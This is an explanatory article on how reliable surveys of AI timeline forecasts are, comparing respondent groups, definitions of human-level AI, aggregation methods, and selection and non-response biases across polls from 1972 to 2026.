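# How reliable are surveys on the timing of human-level AI? Interested non-specialists, handpicked researchers and domain experts compared

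## Who is asked, and what counts as human-level AI

AI timeline surveys ask people to estimate when machines will match humans in all areas. The British AI researcher Donald Michie ran the earliest on record in 1972, polling 67 computer scientists who worked in or near the field. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a catalogue that the research group AI Impacts last updated in January 2024, lists 20. "Human-level AI" is an umbrella term, since nearly every survey defines its target differently and many use another name, often artificial general intelligence (AGI).

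The median forecasts for AGI in two 2026 polls were 17 years apart. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a February poll of 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk, the median respondent gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033. In April and May, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers gave 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

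The two polls used different definitions of AGI. The summit's definition included physical jobs and the panel's did not, which on its face should have made the panel's date earlier, but it was later. So either some other part of the definitions or the choice of respondents matters a great deal.

### What respondents know and how they came to be asked

Reports on these surveys usually describe the respondents only as "experts", without saying what they know or how they came to be included.

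The groups surveyed differ in their knowledge of AI and their record in forecasting. AGI researchers work directly on building a general system. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) described them as a small minority in a field that mostly dealt with specific scientific and engineering problems. Anyone who does research in AI counts as a domain expert, but the term implies no skill in forecasting. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) calls its own respondents "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Interested non-specialists follow or debate the future of AI without doing research in it. Superforecasters have a record in forecasting. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament that a US intelligence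 research agency ran, and their known record is in geopolitics.

Surveys also differ in how they recruit people. A sample is self-selected if people entered it by joining a group, attending an event or answering an open call. It is handpicked if the survey's authors or an event's organisers chose the people one at a time. A third method is to invite people from a list, called the sampling frame. Grace and colleagues did this for AI Impacts in 2023 with researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part.

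In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom, both philosophers, surveyed four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (43 of 88 answered), attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence, or AGI (72 of 111), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (26 of about 250) and the 100 most cited authors in AI (29 answered). Across all 170 answers, the median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040. The AGI attendees, who gave 72 of those answers, also had a median of 2040, while the other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050. If the Greek researchers had answered at the same rate as the AGI attendees, the pooled median would probably have been later.

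Two small efforts fill gaps in the larger surveys. Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 people in 2011 and 2012, about half of them in AGI. The economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI specialists how far their own subfields had come.

| | Self-selected | Handpicked | From a sampling frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | AGI conference attendees, 2012 (72 people) | Kruel's interviews, 2011–12 (37) | – |
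| Other AI researchers | Greek AI association, 2013 (26) | Hanson's informal poll (about 10) | Authors at six AI venues, 2023 (2,778) |
| Interested non-specialists | Philosophy and theory of AI conference attendees, 2012 (43) | Summit poll, 2026 (59) | – |
| Trained forecasters | – | – | Superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 2026 |

Some of these placements are arguable. The Greek researchers chose to join their association, but its mailing list is also a sampling frame. The summit's guests presumably included some technical researchers. Superforecasters come from a pool with a published entry rule, so the pool is something like a list, though nobody drew it up with AI in mind. The empty cell in the top row matters more. It means that no survey in the AI Impacts catalogue starts from a full list of AGI researchers, so evidence about their views comes from those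 who went to the conferences or whom an interviewer picked.

Surveys that use the same definition of human-level AI can get very different answers depending on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes an open-call survey from around the start of 2025, whose 421 respondents came mostly through posts on X and a newsletter. It used the AI Impacts definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, whereas the published AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed for AI Impacts in late 2023 gave 2047. The year or so between the surveys may explain part of the gap, since the AI Impacts date had moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Ignorance of AI doesn't explain the rest very well, because 73% of the open-call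 respondents said they had professional or academic experience in the field, though mostly five years or less.

### How a timing question works

In some surveys, respondents give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. In others, they give the probability that it will arrive within 10, 20 or 40 years. Müller and Bostrom asked for years. Grace and colleagues used both forms, each on a random half of their respondents.

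Either way, each person ends up with three points on a curve that climbs as the years go by. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. Call it $F_i(t)$, respondent $i$'s probability that the milestone has arrived by year $t$. They then average the curves of all $n$ respondents at every year:

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

The headline date is the year in which $\bar F(t)$ reaches 50%. Müller and Bostrom used a simpler method, taking the median of the respondents' 50% years. Both results can be called "the median forecast", but they measure different things and need not agree. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that the type of curve hardly affects the combined result, but that taking the median of the curves instead of their mean affects it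 a lot.

Hardly anybody uses the mean year as a headline figure, because a few very late answers can raise it sharply, and no answer can be earlier than the survey itself to offset them. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year from 2012 to 5000, and the median year for a 50% chance was 2040, while the mean was 2081. The gap is much larger in the 2023 data. Among people asked for years, the median answer was 20 years until a 50% chance of HLMI, while the mean in Adamczewski's tabulation is 1,310 years.

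Müller and Bostrom let respondents answer "never" when asked when human-level AI would arrive, but left those answers out of their averages and medians. Only 4% of respondents answered "never" for a 50% chance, so the omission has little effect there. About one in six did for a 90% chance, so the reported median of 2075 is too early as a summary of the whole group.

Someone whose 50% year is 2040 also isn't predicting that human-level AI will arrive in that year, only that it is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never. The probability curve around the 50% year can be very wide. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks put the arrival of advanced AI at 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. Adamczewski recommends always quoting two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80%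 years, instead of the 50% year alone.

Disagreement between people is different from the uncertainty in each person's forecast. The middle half of the summit respondents gave years between 2031 and 2036 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. Their midpoints were close together, but each person could still have been very uncertain. In the online discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, one reader pointed to Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its early dates. His forecast for artificial superintelligence ran from a 10% chance by 2027 to a 90% chance by 2195.

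The panel's median year of 2050 is also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%, and 2050 is the median year if this happens. Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance of AGI by the median year gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, although medians of separate answers do not strictly multiply. Without the condition, the panel's even-odds year is later than 2050, and so further from the summit's 2033.

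Respondents to several older surveys were asked only when human-level AI would arrive, with no mention of probabilities. AI Impacts considers it unclear whether they answered with something like the year by which they thought its arrival was 50% likely.

### Definitions of human-level AI

| Survey and term | What machines must do | Physical work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom: HLMI | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | Not excluded | No condition |
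| Grace and colleagues: HLMI | Every task, better than human workers and unaided | Included | Below human workers |
| Grace and colleagues: full automation of labor (FAOL) | Every occupation, better than human workers | Included | Below human workers |
| Summit poll, 2026: AGI | More than 90% of job roles in the 2025 economy, better than human workers | Included | Below human workers |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | In every mainly non-physical occupation, beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | Excluded | Up to five times human labour |

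Some of these targets are harder to reach than others. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers can also do most professions as well as a typical human, but the reverse does not follow. Both definitions are abbreviated as HLMI, so readers can easily mistake the difference between a 2013 date and a 2023 date for a change of opinion. The summit's AGI is essentially FAOL without the last tenth of jobs, which may well take the longest to automate.

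The panel's definition doesn't fit on the same scale. It is easier to meet than the summit's in that it excludes physical work and allows the system to cost five times as much as a human. It is harder in that the system must outperform very good professionals in every non-physical occupation and must be on sale. The summit's definition, like both AI Impacts definitions, requires only that the machines could be built. The net effect of these differences is unknown. One summit respondent estimated that asking only about computer jobs would bring their date forward by one to three years, which is small compared with the 17-year gap.

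Even when the same people are asked, their dates can differ widely depending on how human-level AI is defined. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 attendees at an AGI conference in 2009. According to Müller and Bostrom's summary, the attendees gave a 50% chance that AI would pass a third-grade school exam by 2030, pass the Turing test (conversing so well that a judge cannot tell the machine from a person) by 2040, and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045.

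Later accounts of the surveys also change the definitions. Epoch AI notes that the HLMI question in the open-call survey seemingly included robotics, since it covered every task. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, an account of the same survey by one of its partners, describes HLMI as AI that beats humans at every *cognitive* task, which is much easier to achieve. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although respondents were told to think of "feasibility, not adoption". The review is more reliable in its broader judgement that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement over dates.

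### Three senses of reliability

People who call a timeline survey reliable or unreliable may mean any of three things. One is whether the sample represents the group it claims to, which can only be checked if that group is defined. Nobody can check whether 421 people who answered an open call are typical, because there is no list to compare them with. A sampling frame provides that list but doesn't prevent non-response bias. In 2023 only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and the other 85% may think differently, though the team looked for signs of this and found nothing large. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* points out that an aggregate forecast can also shift over time purely because different people are forecasting.

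Reliability can also mean getting the same answers when the same question is worded differently. The 2023 survey does badly on this measure, despite its careful sampling. Respondents asked for years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) look like nearly the same event, since occupations consist of tasks, yet the dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues allow that respondents may see a real difference between the two. If there is none, at most one of the dates can be right, and better sampling would not resolve the discrepancy.

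Nobody can yet score forecasts of human-level AI. Even once it arrives, a single 50% year would be weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because a person who gives one thinks a later arrival is just as likely. Shorter-range forecasts can be checked now. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The superforecasters' good record in geopolitics evidently was not enough to make them accurate about AI. The open-call respondents do not represent any identifiable group, yet their median forecasts a year ahead almost exactly matched two of five AI benchmark scores, according to Epoch AI. They also expected the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion, but it reached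 $30.4 billion.

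## How the choice of respondents can move a forecast

AI researchers may expect human-level AI sooner than equally well-informed outsiders would, simply because people who expect fast progress are more likely to become AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes this argument and concludes that AI researchers' dates are probably too early, that AGI researchers' dates are even more so, and that the error runs to decades. The argument has three steps:

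1. A person's forecast reflects what they know about AI, but also an outlook that has little to do with that knowledge, such as general optimism or a view of how technology has developed in the past.
2. People whose outlook makes them expect early success are more likely to enter the field. The same thing happens again when AI researchers decide whether to work on AGI.
3. The field's average date is therefore earlier than it would be if someone picked people at random and taught them everything the researchers know.

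### Testing the three steps

The first step depends on how people arrive at a date. If they all used an explicit method, such as extending a measured trend, their general optimism would have little influence. AI Impacts therefore limits the argument to forecasts based on personal judgement, as most timeline forecasts seem to be. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, question wording produced a 17-year gap, which would be odd if respondents were calculating their answers.

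A difference in initial outlook also affects forecasts only if it lasts through years of learning about AI. Suppose a researcher's forecast is a weighted average of their initial view and the evidence they have seen since. Half of the original difference remains if the evidence gets half the weight, but only a tenth remains if it gets nine-tenths. The evidence on human-level AI doesn't seem to be that decisive, since forecasts in 2015 still differed by about a century, according to AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*.

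The second step has some support in economic theory. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that people who pick the option they think most likely to succeed tend to pick one whose chances they have overestimated. Suppose students are choosing between AI and biology, and each slightly misjudges the prospects of both. They will mostly enter the field they overrate, so each field fills up with people who are too optimistic about it, even though nobody has reasoned badly.

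How much this applies to human-level AI depends on why people go into AI research. A student who joined to improve machine translation may never have thought about human-level AI, so the effect should be much stronger among AGI researchers than in the field as a whole. Money is another motive. In August 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that job candidates at the AI company Anthropic were asked a blunt question about money, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that people were joining for the wrong reasons. People who join for the salary weaken the link between views about AI and the decision to enter the field. Someone who expects human-level AI within five years might also see little point in starting a five-year doctorate.

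Nobody has tested the third step directly, since that would mean training randomly chosen people as AI researchers. The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks came fairly close to such a test. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked on its questions for four months, in four stages of deliberation. The superforecasters had not entered the tournament through a career in AI, but they were far from a random group, and four months is a short time for training.

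Even if all three steps hold, they show only that researchers' dates are earlier than those of informed outsiders, not that they are too early. If informed outsiders would expect human-level AI too late, selection could make the researchers' dates more accurate. Todd found slight evidence of this: superforecasters underestimated recent progress by more than AI experts did.

### How large the shift could be

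In an invented example, suppose everyone is equally well informed, and the number of years people expect to wait for human-level AI is normally distributed, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. If only the 10% with the shortest expected waits become AI researchers, the mean wait among researchers is about 15 years. The average forecast in a survey of researchers would then be about 35 years earlier than in a survey of the whole population, even though the researchers know no more than anyone else.

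Real careers depend on much more than outlook. Suppose instead that people differ in how strongly they are drawn to the field, that this pull has a correlation of only 0.3 with expecting a short wait, and that the 10% who feel it most strongly enter. For normal distributions, the shift is

$$\text{shift}=\rho\,\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{q}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of expected waits, $q$ the share of people who enter, $z$ the cut-off that leaves a share $q$ in the tail of a standard normal curve, and $\varphi(z)$ the height of the curve at that point. With $q$ at 10%, the fraction comes to 1.755, and the shift is 0.3 × 20 × 1.755, or about 10 years. So even a weak link between outlook and entry can move a survey's date by a decade. The shift grows slowly as the field gets more exclusive. If one person in a thousand enters instead of one in ten, it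 is about 20 years.

Most of the distortion is in the smaller group. In the extreme version of the example, the 90% who stay out have a mean wait of about 54 years, only four more than the whole population. AI Impacts uses the same reasoning to estimate the real effect from the gaps between groups in a collection of published predictions. These gaps are roughly two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and everyone else. AI Impacts treats them as an upper limit on the selection bias and argues that most of each gap should come from the smaller, more selected group.

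The upper limit on the selection effect assumes that nothing important pushes forecasts in the opposite direction, but AI Impacts itself says that expertise could make dates either earlier or later. If knowing the obstacles added 15 years to AGI researchers' forecasts and selection took off 35, the observed gap would be 20 years, which is 15 years less than the selection effect. AI Impacts also concedes that it is hard to rule out expertise as the cause of the gaps, so "decades" is a guess about the size of the bias, not a measurement.

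Selection into a field distorts an overall average only if its members supply more than their share of the forecasts, as AGI researchers did. Of the 41 statements since 2000 that AI Impacts counted in the collection, 13 came from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from others. About 80% of the surveys it had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those targeted AGI researchers specifically.

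### When some people don't answer

Selection can happen a second time, when invited people decide whether to answer. In another invented population, half the people expect to wait 20 years and the other half 60, so the population's mean is 40. If 20% of the first half and 10% of the second answer the survey, 1,000 invitations bring in 100 answers of 20 years and 50 of 60 years. The respondents' mean is about 33 years, seven years below the population's.

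There is a general formula for this error. If $r$ is a person's probability of responding, $\bar r$ its average across everyone invited, and $y$ the person's opinion, then in a large survey

$$\text{non-response bias in the mean}\approx\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,y)}{\bar r}$$

The covariance measures whether people with higher values of $y$ are more or less likely to respond. In the example it is −1, and dividing by the average response probability of 0.15 gives a bias of −6.7 years. If opinion and willingness to answer are unrelated, the covariance and the bias are both zero, however few people reply.

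A response rate gives only the bottom half of this fraction. The same population can produce very different results at the same rate:

| Response rate among those expecting 20 years | Response rate among those expecting 60 years | Overall response rate | Respondents' mean (true mean: 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 15% | 33 years |
| 15% | 15% | 15% | 40 years |
| 10% | 20% | 15% | 47 years |
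| 40% | 20% | 30% | 33 years |
| 40% | 10% | 25% | 28 years |

In the fourth row, everyone's response rate doubles and the bias stays the same. In the last row, reminders have worked only on people who expect a short wait, so the overall response rate is higher but the result is less accurate. Inviting more people doesn't remove the bias either, as *Unit non-response*, a chapter on survey methods, points out.

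A high response rate does limit the bias, which can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{(1-\bar r)/\bar r}$. For a standard deviation of 20 years, that limit is under 7 years at a 90% response rate but 48 years at 15%, which is too large to be reassuring.

Surveys on other subjects support this. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) describes a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between non-response rates and bias. In one comparison, the Pew Research Center ran a quick survey with a 25% response rate and a slower, more rigorous one with 50%, and 77 of 84 results were statistically indistinguishable. A Belgian health survey had a higher response rate, about 61%, but its estimate of poor health was 19% lower than that of the national census, which almost everyone had answered.

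Researchers often try to correct for non-response by weighting, which means counting answers more heavily when they come from groups that responded less. This works if the researchers know which trait made people respond. When women answered a US survey on adult education more often than men, weighting by sex solved the problem. Weighting by traits such as age or sex failed for surveys of volunteering, because people who volunteer are also more willing to answer surveys, even within the same demographic group.

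Timeline surveys could easily have the volunteering problem. A researcher who thinks human-level AI is close may find a questionnaire about it more interesting than a colleague who thinks the subject is silly. Statisticians call non-response "non-ignorable" when, as *Estimating response probabilities* puts it, the variable of interest is itself a cause of whether people respond. A list of conference authors may show their countries and publications, but not when they expect human-level AI. Grace and colleagues did check for participation bias, but such checks can only compare traits that are also known for the people who didn't respond.

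The formula also applies to open calls, even though their response rate is unknown. If people who expect human-level AI soon are twice as likely to answer, the bias is the same whether one person in ten replies or one in ten thousand.

### Other reasons for early dates

Early dates may have causes unrelated to who enters the field or who answers. In the blog post *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) compared selection with two such causes. One was that AGI researchers might be close enough to the work to know that human-level AI is coming, while the news takes time to reach everyone else. Other AI researchers, who hear some of it, would then give dates between those of AGI researchers and the public. Selection would produce the same pattern.

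The other was the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take. AGI researchers are working on human-level AI, so if they underestimate how long it will take, their timelines will be too short. A specialist in, say, speech recognition has less reason to make this mistake about AI in general, but may well make it about speech recognition.

Wishful thinking could explain early dates among people who look forward to human-level AI. In Mayraz's (2011) model of decision-making, beliefs depend partly on what people want to be true. This explanation fits the guests at the 2026 summit on existential risk much less well, because their median date was 2033 even though they presumably would have liked more time. However, the model also allows for unrealistic pessimism, so fear might pull dates forward too.

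Career and funding interests could have a similar effect, since it is easier to raise money for a goal that looks close. The best evidence comes from outside AI. *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) examined a German survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998 that asked experts about many future technologies. The more highly respondents rated their own knowledge of a topic, the more optimistic they were about it. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. Tichy attributed the optimism to the experts' own involvement and to their underestimating how hard it is to put an innovation into practice and spread it. The difference between business and academia is about what one would expect if money matters, but it may also arise because optimists prefer to work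 in business.

AI Impacts also considered the "Maes-Garreau law", people's supposed tendency to predict that important technologies will arrive shortly before their own deaths. It concluded that this probably does not substantially affect AI forecasts.

### Why near dates get published

Public predictions are also selected by who chooses to make them and who chooses to record them, and AI Impacts (2015) expects both choices to favour early dates. Someone who thinks human-level AI is ten years away has more reason to write a book about it than someone who thinks it is a century away, and publishers are probably keener on the first book. People also like to state views they think others don't share, but that should bring out very late dates as well as very early ones, so by itself it doesn't favour either.

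The way predictions are recorded adds to the problem. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have a bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of predictions, which AI Impacts used, included Kurzweil's side but left out Kapor's, because "not by 2029" gives no date. In another case, people apparently chose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The collection recorded the first answer as a prediction of 70 years and ignored the other two. A date recorded this way mostly reflects the questioner's choice of year. AI Impacts says it has since tried to minimise such errors in the data.

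Even careful record-keeping wouldn't fully solve this. AI Impacts imagines ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and expect human-level AI in a different decade of the 21st century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the other five have no reason to, since it isn't part of the world they are describing. The median prediction in the books will fall in the 2020s, although the median belief of the ten authors is around 2050.

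Real data suggest a smaller effect. AI Impacts very roughly estimates that median dates in surveys were less than a decade later than those in comparable public statements. Surveys should be less affected because they also include people who would never have volunteered a prediction. An open-call survey is presumably somewhere in between, since its respondents volunteered.

### Telling the causes apart

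Grace tried to separate the explanations by plotting the share of each group that expected human-level AI by each year. If AGI researchers suffer from the planning fallacy, their curve might look like that of other AI researchers with every predicted wait cut by the same fraction, such as half. If selection explains the difference, their curve should look like the other researchers' curve with extra weight on the early part. If AGI researchers really know more, their predictions might fall in a narrower band of dates, or leave a gap at dates they know to be wrong. These curves all look much alike and roughly fit the data, so Grace concluded that their shapes couldn't distinguish the explanations.

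The same difficulty comes up in a much larger survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). It found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Selection could explain this, because people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to apply to an AI company. Knowledge of AI could also explain it, as 59% of staff said that AI cut the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the US adults who use AI at work. A third possible explanation is self-interest, as the staff presumably do better if the company does.

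A Korean summary of the report, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), adds that the poll covered 1,334 staff from all departments and 10,980 adults, and that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. The researchers suggest that the groups differ in their experience of AI. That may be right, but selection would explain the agreement about the present just as well, since people's outlook should matter most for things that nobody can check yet. The groups were also surveyed differently. The adults came from an online panel that people sign up for, and the researchers left out the 12% to 21% who answered "don't know" on each question. The staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

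Following people over time would give better evidence. Researchers could ask students when they expect human-level AI before they choose a specialty, and ask them again ten years later. If selection is the main cause, the future AGI researchers will already give earlier dates than other students. If the cause is knowledge, the planning fallacy or career interest, the gap should appear only after they join the field.

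Other comparisons could separate those three. People with the planning fallacy should be more realistic about a rival team's project than about their own. Career interest should matter less in anonymous answers and among people who have retired or left the field with nothing at stake, although some people leave because they have changed their minds. If insiders really know more, their short-range forecasts should be more accurate, and outsiders who get the same information should move towards the insiders' dates. A company like Anthropic could also compare its researchers with employees, such as accountants, who joined for other reasons. If both groups expect equally fast progress, access to the newest models is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

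### Why specialists might be too late

Specialists may also give later dates than outsiders, because they know which methods have failed and which problems have no known solution, whereas an outsider may see only an impressive demonstration. Tichy's results count against this as a general rule, because the respondents who rated their knowledge highest underestimated the practical difficulties. But most of the technologies surveyed were presumably much better defined than human-level AI, whose obstacles may be easier to see from inside the field.

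Social pressure can also push forecasts later. A researcher who thinks human-level AI is ten years away may say thirty to avoid sounding like a crank. Critics of grand claims seek each other out, as enthusiasts do. A conference on the philosophy of AI may attract people who doubt that machines can think at all. Researchers who are tired of the hype may answer a survey about human-level AI in order to say so.

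If critics are more likely to answer than enthusiasts, the covariance in the non-response formula is positive and the survey's date is too late, as in the third row of the table. If both groups are equally likely to answer, their effects on the mean cancel out. Suppose a third of the population expects to wait 20 years, a third 40 and a third 60, and the two outer groups are twice as likely to answer as the middle one. The respondents' mean is 40 years, which is correct, but 80% of them expect to wait either 20 or 60 years, compared with 67% of the population, so the field looks more divided than it is.

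## Polls of conference-goers, readers and invited circles

Seven small polls between 2005 and 2012 collected forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive from people who had attended a conference, contributed to a series of reports, read a certain blog or received an unsolicited email. The AGI enthusiasts among them mostly expected it within about 20 to 40 years. Two other groups expected it much later, so polling people who share an interest doesn't always produce early dates.

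### AGI enthusiasts

The poll with the most answers is the hardest to interpret. In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein asked online, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?", and 888 people replied. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes them as "friends" of some unspecified kind and reports that about half gave dates before 2050. Klein had ties to the field, since Müller and Bostrom place him at the AI company Novamente and the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with future AI, though AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) describes him only as "a guy with a blog" who polled his readers. A random sample of 888 people would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, but Klein's respondents weren't a random sample of any identifiable group, so their number does little to make the result more trustworthy.

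Two years later, 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in Washington answered a much more detailed questionnaire. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) concluded that most of them expected human-level AI in the coming decades, but that participants strongly disagreed about the timing and order of the milestones. According to *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine article about the same poll, 17 of the 21 were doing AI research. Six were doctoral students, four were faculty members, and most of the others worked for companies or independent research groups.

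AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives 2020, 2040 and 2075 as the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI passing the Turing test. AI Impacts uses these as the poll's dates for human-level AI, although a machine could hold a convincing conversation without matching people at everything else. When some participants asked what the test involved, the organisers told them to imagine an hour of conversation instead of five minutes, because a chatbot might trick its way through the shorter test. One participant thought Nobel-quality research would be easier for a machine than the Turing test, since a scientist doesn't have to fake human quirks.

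The questionnaire also asked what would happen if AGI research received $100 billion a year, though a typo turned this into $1 billion on some forms. The dates moved by only a few years. Several participants thought that so much money would slow the work down, for instance because scholars would turn to fundraising and administration. Goertzel and colleagues considered these answers sincere, since these participants had the most to gain from more funding. This is weak evidence against the idea that AGI researchers give early dates to attract money, because someone can be honest about what money would achieve and still exaggerate how close the goal is.

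After the AGI-11 conference, the writer James Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed two questions to attendees. Mills (2018) reports in *AGI-11 survey*, an AI Impacts page, that 60 people answered, out of more than 200 registrations. They chose a period in which they believed AGI "(however I define it)" would be "effectively implemented". Nearly half chose "before 2030", and nearly 90% chose some period before 2100. About 85% believed that AGI would be good for humankind. Because respondents used their own definitions of AGI, two people with identical expectations could choose different periods. Many respondents also complained about the options.

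These three polls are connected through Ben Goertzel, who helped run both conference polls and led Novamente, where Klein worked. Some of the same people may well have answered more than one poll, so the polls' rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three unconnected groups would be.

### Kruel's interviews and the Oxford conference

In 2011 Alexander Kruel began emailing academics outside his own circle to ask about AI and its risks. His template, which LessWrong's *Interview Series On Risks From AI* reproduces, opens with "Dear Professor/Dr", asks for the recipient's opinion "as a noted expert" and requests permission to publish the answers. His respondents therefore answered publicly under their own names, unlike people filling in an anonymous questionnaire.

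AI Impacts lists 37 participants beside a median date of 2035 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. But its *Kruel AI Interviews* shows that the median comes from only the 20 who gave full numerical answers. In the most extreme case, if the other 17 all expected human-level AI later than those 20 did, the median of all 37 could be as late as the second-latest of the 20 recorded dates. The true effect is surely smaller, since seven of the 17 gave enough detail for AI Impacts to use their answers elsewhere. Still, people who think human-level AI is remote or unpredictable seem more likely than others to refuse to name a year.

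AI Impacts classified the 27 interviewees with usable predictions as 10 AGI researchers, 13 other AI researchers, one futurist and three others. AGI researchers were thus 37% of the group, somewhat less than the "around half" that AI Impacts gives in its general overview of surveys.

Kruel's question also made it easier to give an early date. He asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, "perhaps unevenly", and told people to assume favourable politics and economics. Such an AI could arrive well before one that matches people at everything. Most interviewees found it implausible that badly designed AI would cause human extinction, and one, the AI researcher Pat Hayes, called the whole idea ludicrous.

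The Winter Intelligence conference, held by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in January 2011, had a more varied crowd. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) collected 35 forms there for *Machine Intelligence Survey*, a response rate of about 41%. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering and six in philosophy, and the rest came from business and other academic fields. The form defined human-level machine intelligence (also abbreviated HLMI) as AI that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents were to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress.

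The median dates for human-level AI were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. The middle half of the 50% dates ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two people considered human-level AI impossible. The biggest difference from AGI-09 was in the 90% dates. Attendees there gave 2075 for the Turing test and 2100 for Nobel-quality research, the later of which is 50 years before the Oxford date.

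Sandberg and Bostrom found no strong link between people's professional background and their views. If that is right, the event a person chose to attend may be a better guide to their views than their job is. But with groups of six or eight people, only very large differences would have shown up. The tests listed in the report also cover topics such as who would build AI and what the consequences would be, not when it would arrive. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves called the poll informal, pointed out that the group was self-selected and suspected that people who had travelled to the conference together shared the same views.

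### Two groups that gave late dates

The latest median date in any of the seven polls came from people enthusiastic about technology in general. *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations* (Bainbridge and Roco, 2005) is the third in a series of reports on how nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science might merge. For an appendix, William Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation asked 26 contributors to the series when each of 76 inventions would arrive and how beneficial it would be. One was the ability to build "machines that are functionally equivalent to the human brain". Their median date for it was 2085, and they rated its benefit 5.6 out of 10 on average, according to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*.

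The contributors were generally optimistic about technology, with median dates of 2050 or earlier for at least 67 of the 76 inventions. These included robots that perform surgery deep inside the body and factories run through direct links to workers' brains. The contributors expected a complete map of the connections in the human brain by 2050 and a machine equivalent to the brain 35 years after the map, which suggests that many of them thought of human-level AI as a problem in brain science. AI Impacts found that few of them worked in AI.

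Bainbridge's questionnaire covered 76 inventions, so strong opinions about AI probably weren't what led people to answer it. Non-response bias caused by interest in the topic should therefore be small, which is an advantage over the AGI polls. The disadvantage is that most respondents knew little about the subject. Bainbridge didn't expect accurate predictions, and described the dates as a convenient way to record the contributors' judgement of how far away each goal still was.

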